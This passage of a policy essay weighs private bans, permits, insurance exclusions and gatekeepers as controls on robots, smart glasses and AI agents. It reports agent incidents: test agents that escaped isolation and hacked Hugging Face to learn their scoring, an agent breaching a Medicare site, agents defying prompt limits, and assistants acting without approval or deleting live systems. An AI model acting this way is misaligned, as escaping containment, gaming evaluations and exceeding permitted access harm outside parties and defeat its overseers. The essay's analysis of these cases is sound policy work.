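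A permit could make it easier for a hotel or shopping centre to decide whether to admit a robot, though it does not oblige the owner to admit it. Staff can check a permit number, but they can't inspect a battery or test whether a machine will stop before it hits a child. Certification similarly let hoverboard makers back into the market. An airline that now refuses any robot shaped like a person could instead accept robots with a permit that covered battery safety.

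Permits can also deal with dangers that no single owner would notice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, as the rules require, but so many sent confirmation requests to the company's staff at once that the system was overloaded. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and staff had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold for almost an hour.

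Each car had behaved cautiously, so a permit process that tested them one at a time might have approved them all. Moe and Andrews suggest requiring backup capacity for emergencies or a minimum ratio of staff to vehicles. Two robotics experts they cite would require further permits once a fleet passes a certain size. A county that expects hundreds of humanoids from the same maker has reason to consider such rules before the robots arrive.

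### Do private bans speed up legislation or delay it?

Private bans might help lawmakers by showing where people object to a technology and which rules work in practice. They might also make a law seem less urgent, because a minister can say the problem is under control if the most worried gyms, schools and cinemas have already acted.

Norway offers evidence for both claims. Tung urged companies to set their own rules as a stopgap while her panel worked, and at that point she still opposed a ban. This is roughly what the second claim predicts. But the pressure continued. The Socialist Left party (SV) called the government passive and prepared its own proposal for a ban in parliament, according to Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller*. Less than six weeks after Tung's appeal, the government announced a plan for a ban.

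The schools' bans may have made a national ban easier to imagine, and schools are prominent on the government's list of places. But these bans are weak evidence that private bans speed up legislation, because the schools acted after a minister had asked them to. The clearest change between August and October was the appointment of a new minister. The Consumer Council and SV had also called publicly for a ban before schools returned from the summer holidays.

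Public rules can also influence private ones. National Law Review's *AI Glasses Not a Good Look in New York Courthouses* (2026) discusses what the court ban may signal to other organisations. Norwegian universities, most of which are public, started writing their rules after the government promised a law. So the order in which a private ban and a statute appeared doesn't show which caused the other.

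Bans are also a poor way to learn what a technology does. A restaurant that bans smart glasses learns that some customers dislike them, but not how often wearers would have filmed anyone. Chicago learned more by allowing a trial of delivery robots. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the trial, and over a quarter of them had also submitted reports of collisions, injuries or blocked wheelchairs and pushchairs. People who sign a petition are not a fair sample of pedestrians, but their reports give the city specific problems to investigate. An alderman cited the strong local reaction to justify blocking any expansion in his area.

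The older cases offer little evidence that private bans prevent laws. Most American white-collar workers already had smoke-free workplaces by 1999, and states kept passing smoke-free laws for years afterward. Those laws might have come sooner if office workers had still been breathing smoke, but it is equally possible that people used to clean air at work began to expect it in bars. The national figures can't separate these effects.

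Weyerhaeuser's ban sped up legislation, but the law went against the company. Firing people over guns in their own cars made the ban a political cause, and the legislature barred every employer in the state from imposing one like it. Bans on AI products could provoke the same reaction if they take away something people care about, such as a job or an aid for a disability. A cinema is unlikely to provoke it by asking a customer to put his glasses in his pocket for two hours.

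On this evidence, private bans have a modest effect on legislation. They can draw attention to a problem and give lawmakers a list of places to start with, but officials usually had other reasons to act, such as the old rule against cameras in New York's courts. The argument that bans delay legislation rests mostly on the few weeks when Tung relied on employers. Delay is more plausible for harms that stay out of the news. An opposition party and a data protection authority kept asking about smart glasses, but few people ask about a risk they believe their employer has already dealt with.

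## Which risks from AI agents can private bans not reach?

A private ban can reduce a risk only if someone is in a position to block the agent before it does harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the agency responsible for the site did not find out until September. A workplace ban on agents would not have helped, because the agent came from outside the agency.

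| Risk | Who could stop the agent? | What a private ban can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance or secret recording on premises | The owner and staff | A lot, if they notice the device |
| Fraud and disputed orders | The shop, the customer's bank and the card network | Something, mostly at the point of payment |
| Leaks of company data | The employer | A lot on its own machines, little on personal ones |
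| Harm to people who set no rule | Whoever runs the service that the agent uses | Little, unless that business acts for them |
| Intrusion into a system that never admitted the agent | The system's own security staff | Almost nothing |
| Accidents inside the developer's own company | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer restricts itself |

Even where a gatekeeper exists, its protection has gaps. A fraudster's agent can look like an ordinary customer, just as Maria's does, so a shop may have to rely on the bank to check the payment. An employer can keep agents off its own laptops, but its accountant may hold the same files and have no rule against agents.

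Private bans offer less protection to people who never chose to deal with an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. That customer had no chance to refuse the agent. The gym could have banned agents, but the assistant got round the gym's existing limit on early booking, so a ban might not have worked any better.

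Outsiders cannot ban agents that a developer runs on its own systems. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that an in-house agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. When another employee followed the advice, staff gained access to sensitive company and customer information, though Meta says there is no evidence that anyone looked at it. At Amazon's cloud business, an agent with the wrong permissions deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A customer's ban on agents in its own offices would not have protected it from the outage.

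### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

A ban can work if the agent, its user or its maker obeys it, or if a barrier stops the agent. In two break-ins in mid-2026, none of them obeyed and no barrier stopped the agent.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents running its own models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

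Some agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's recorded reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A robots.txt file would hardly have stopped agents that were working their way past passwords. Hugging Face's own security work was what mattered. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents four days later.

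The Australian case began with an ordinary research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed, apparently because the agency's defences held. It then tried a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and got in.

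OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but did not email the agency that ran the site until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff noticed it the next day. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long". According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the agent accessed public and non-public files, but the government did not believe it had reached any personal information.

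Both cases involved internal agents without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence that a shopping agent would break into a website. But they are good evidence that a rule does little to stop an agent that tries to, since breaking into computers was already illegal. OpenAI's own instructions have failed too. AAP, an Australian news agency, describes two further cases in which OpenAI's agents used the internet in ways their prompts forbade.

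Some sites can't protect themselves from agents by restricting access. A wiki depends on visitors to edit its pages, so strict barriers would also keep out the people who write it. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

OpenAI was the gatekeeper best placed to prevent all these incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it quarantined the model chiefly responsible, delayed some training and began restricting its agents' internet access further. These measures are also private exclusions, but OpenAI imposes them on itself and outsiders can't easily check them. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this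 was.

### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Some companies control things that many businesses need, so their refusals could affect many more people than a pub's or an employer's. Of these companies, insurers have gone furthest. Until recently, most business liability policies did not mention AI and so covered many losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers paid for hacking losses they had never priced. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

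Suppose the garden shop's agent puts the wrong dose on a weedkiller label and a customer burns her hands. If the shop's general liability policy has the broadest of the new exclusions, it would not pay. The shop may still use the agent, so the exclusion isn't a ban, but the owner has to decide whether the agent is worth the risk of an uninsured claim.

Insurers reasonably worry that one AI fault can cause many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, argues that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all.

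The office's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, so a single form can affect many businesses. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

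Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions they are allowed to use, though. In July, Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the new wording, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. Some British insurers are instead explicitly including AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

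John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Doyle's colleague Nick Studer expects it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while following an AI-planned route, lawyers could argue for years over whether the injury arose out of AI.

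Insurers answer to state regulators, who review their exclusions. But a customer whose hands are burned in a shop has no part in that review, and she bears the loss if the shop can't afford to compensate her. An exclusion may therefore make businesses more careful while leaving the people they injure worse off.

Separate AI insurance could do more for safety. Munich Re and several start-ups already sell it, with limits of $2 million to $50 million. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, expects certification standards for how businesses manage agents to help insurers judge the risk (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). An insurer could then sell policies only to businesses that require human approval for an agent's risky steps. This would influence companies that need insurance, but a developer as large as OpenAI could probably afford to run its tests without it.

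### App stores, payment networks and cloud hosts

Apple controls how nearly all developers reach iPhone users. In October 2026 it tightened its rules against harmful content and deceptive apps (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). The rules ban apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures, and those that reveal such a feature only after Apple has approved them. Apple says its reviews blocked more than 150,000 apps in the previous year and that it removed 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse (Сизов, 2026, *Apple оновлює правила, щоб заборонити додатки для оголення, що маскуються під звичайні* ["Apple updates its rules to ban nudify apps disguised as ordinary ones"]).

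The rule against hidden features also matters for agents, because a maker can connect an approved app to a more capable model months later, when the reviewer has tested only the old one. Apple's reviewers are also busy. The OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes an 84% surge in submissions to AI coding tools and describes delays of up to 30 days.

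Developers have reason to distrust app stores' power to block software. In March 2026 Apple was blocking updates to some apps that let people write software by describing it to an AI. One of them, Replit, fell from first to third among free developer tools, and its maker blamed this partly on the block. Such apps compete with Apple's own programming software and let people build programs that run outside its store. Apple said it had no rule specifically against them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026). Public officials can also press stores to exclude more apps. In July, San Francisco told Apple and Google to remove apps that make fake nudes, and its city attorney accused both companies of profiting from them through commissions.

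An app store has no control over an agent such as OpenClaw, which people can install on their own computers without it.

Card networks can refuse an agent's payments, but that could not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they weren't buying anything. If Visa refused payments from an agent, the decision would affect every shop that takes its cards, and neither the shops nor their customers would have a vote. The networks have mostly used their position to admit agents, through their verified-agent schemes.

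Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which many agents run, so they can switch an agent off whether or not it obeys rules. There is little public evidence that the largest hosts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have refused agents as a class, and all three sell agents themselves. Amazon used this kind of power in January 2021, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence. It did not need approval from a court or regulator, and the site was offline for about a month.

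A host that acted quickly against agents could easily hurt the wrong customer. During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents took control of part of another customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Cutting off that application would have punished that customer, who was also a victim. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon, and anyone with enough hardware could run those without a cloud host.

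### Why local bans still matter for safety

Keeping agents out of sensitive places gives people time to learn from accidents elsewhere. The agents at Meta and Amazon could do harm because the companies had given them access to important systems. A hospital that keeps agents away from patient records can't have the same accident with its own agent. Nick Durkin of Harness, which sells software tools, told Axios that the engineering teams using AI most aggressively were having more security incidents. He has a commercial interest in the problem, and a comparison of similar firms with and without bans would be much better evidence. Still, the Australian Signals Directorate also advises individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

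Bans might also produce better records, because staff who have to keep agents out have a reason to look for them and record what they find. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, whereas the Medicare agency learned of its own breach from OpenAI. By 20 July, the Hugging Face attack was in the same incident database, as OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). But Hugging Face was looking for intruders of any kind, so its case supports careful monitoring more than bans.

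A victim's records also lack much of what investigators need. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. Only the developer can supply most of that information.

The most promising argument is that bans give companies a commercial reason to make agents safer. After OpenClaw became popular, Nvidia released services that it said would make the agent more secure, and Perplexity advertised its own product to businesses as a safer alternative. Companies advertise security because customers care about it, and an employer that bans an agent clearly shows that it cares. However, Axios attributes the new products to excitement about OpenClaw, not to the bans, and advertising doesn't prove that the products are safer.

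An agent's maker has less reason to fix a fault that hurts only people who don't use the agent. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list wasn't paying for the agent, so its maker would not lose a sale by ignoring the complaint. If enough gyms managed to block the agent, its users could no longer book classes with it, and the maker would have a reason to fix the fault.
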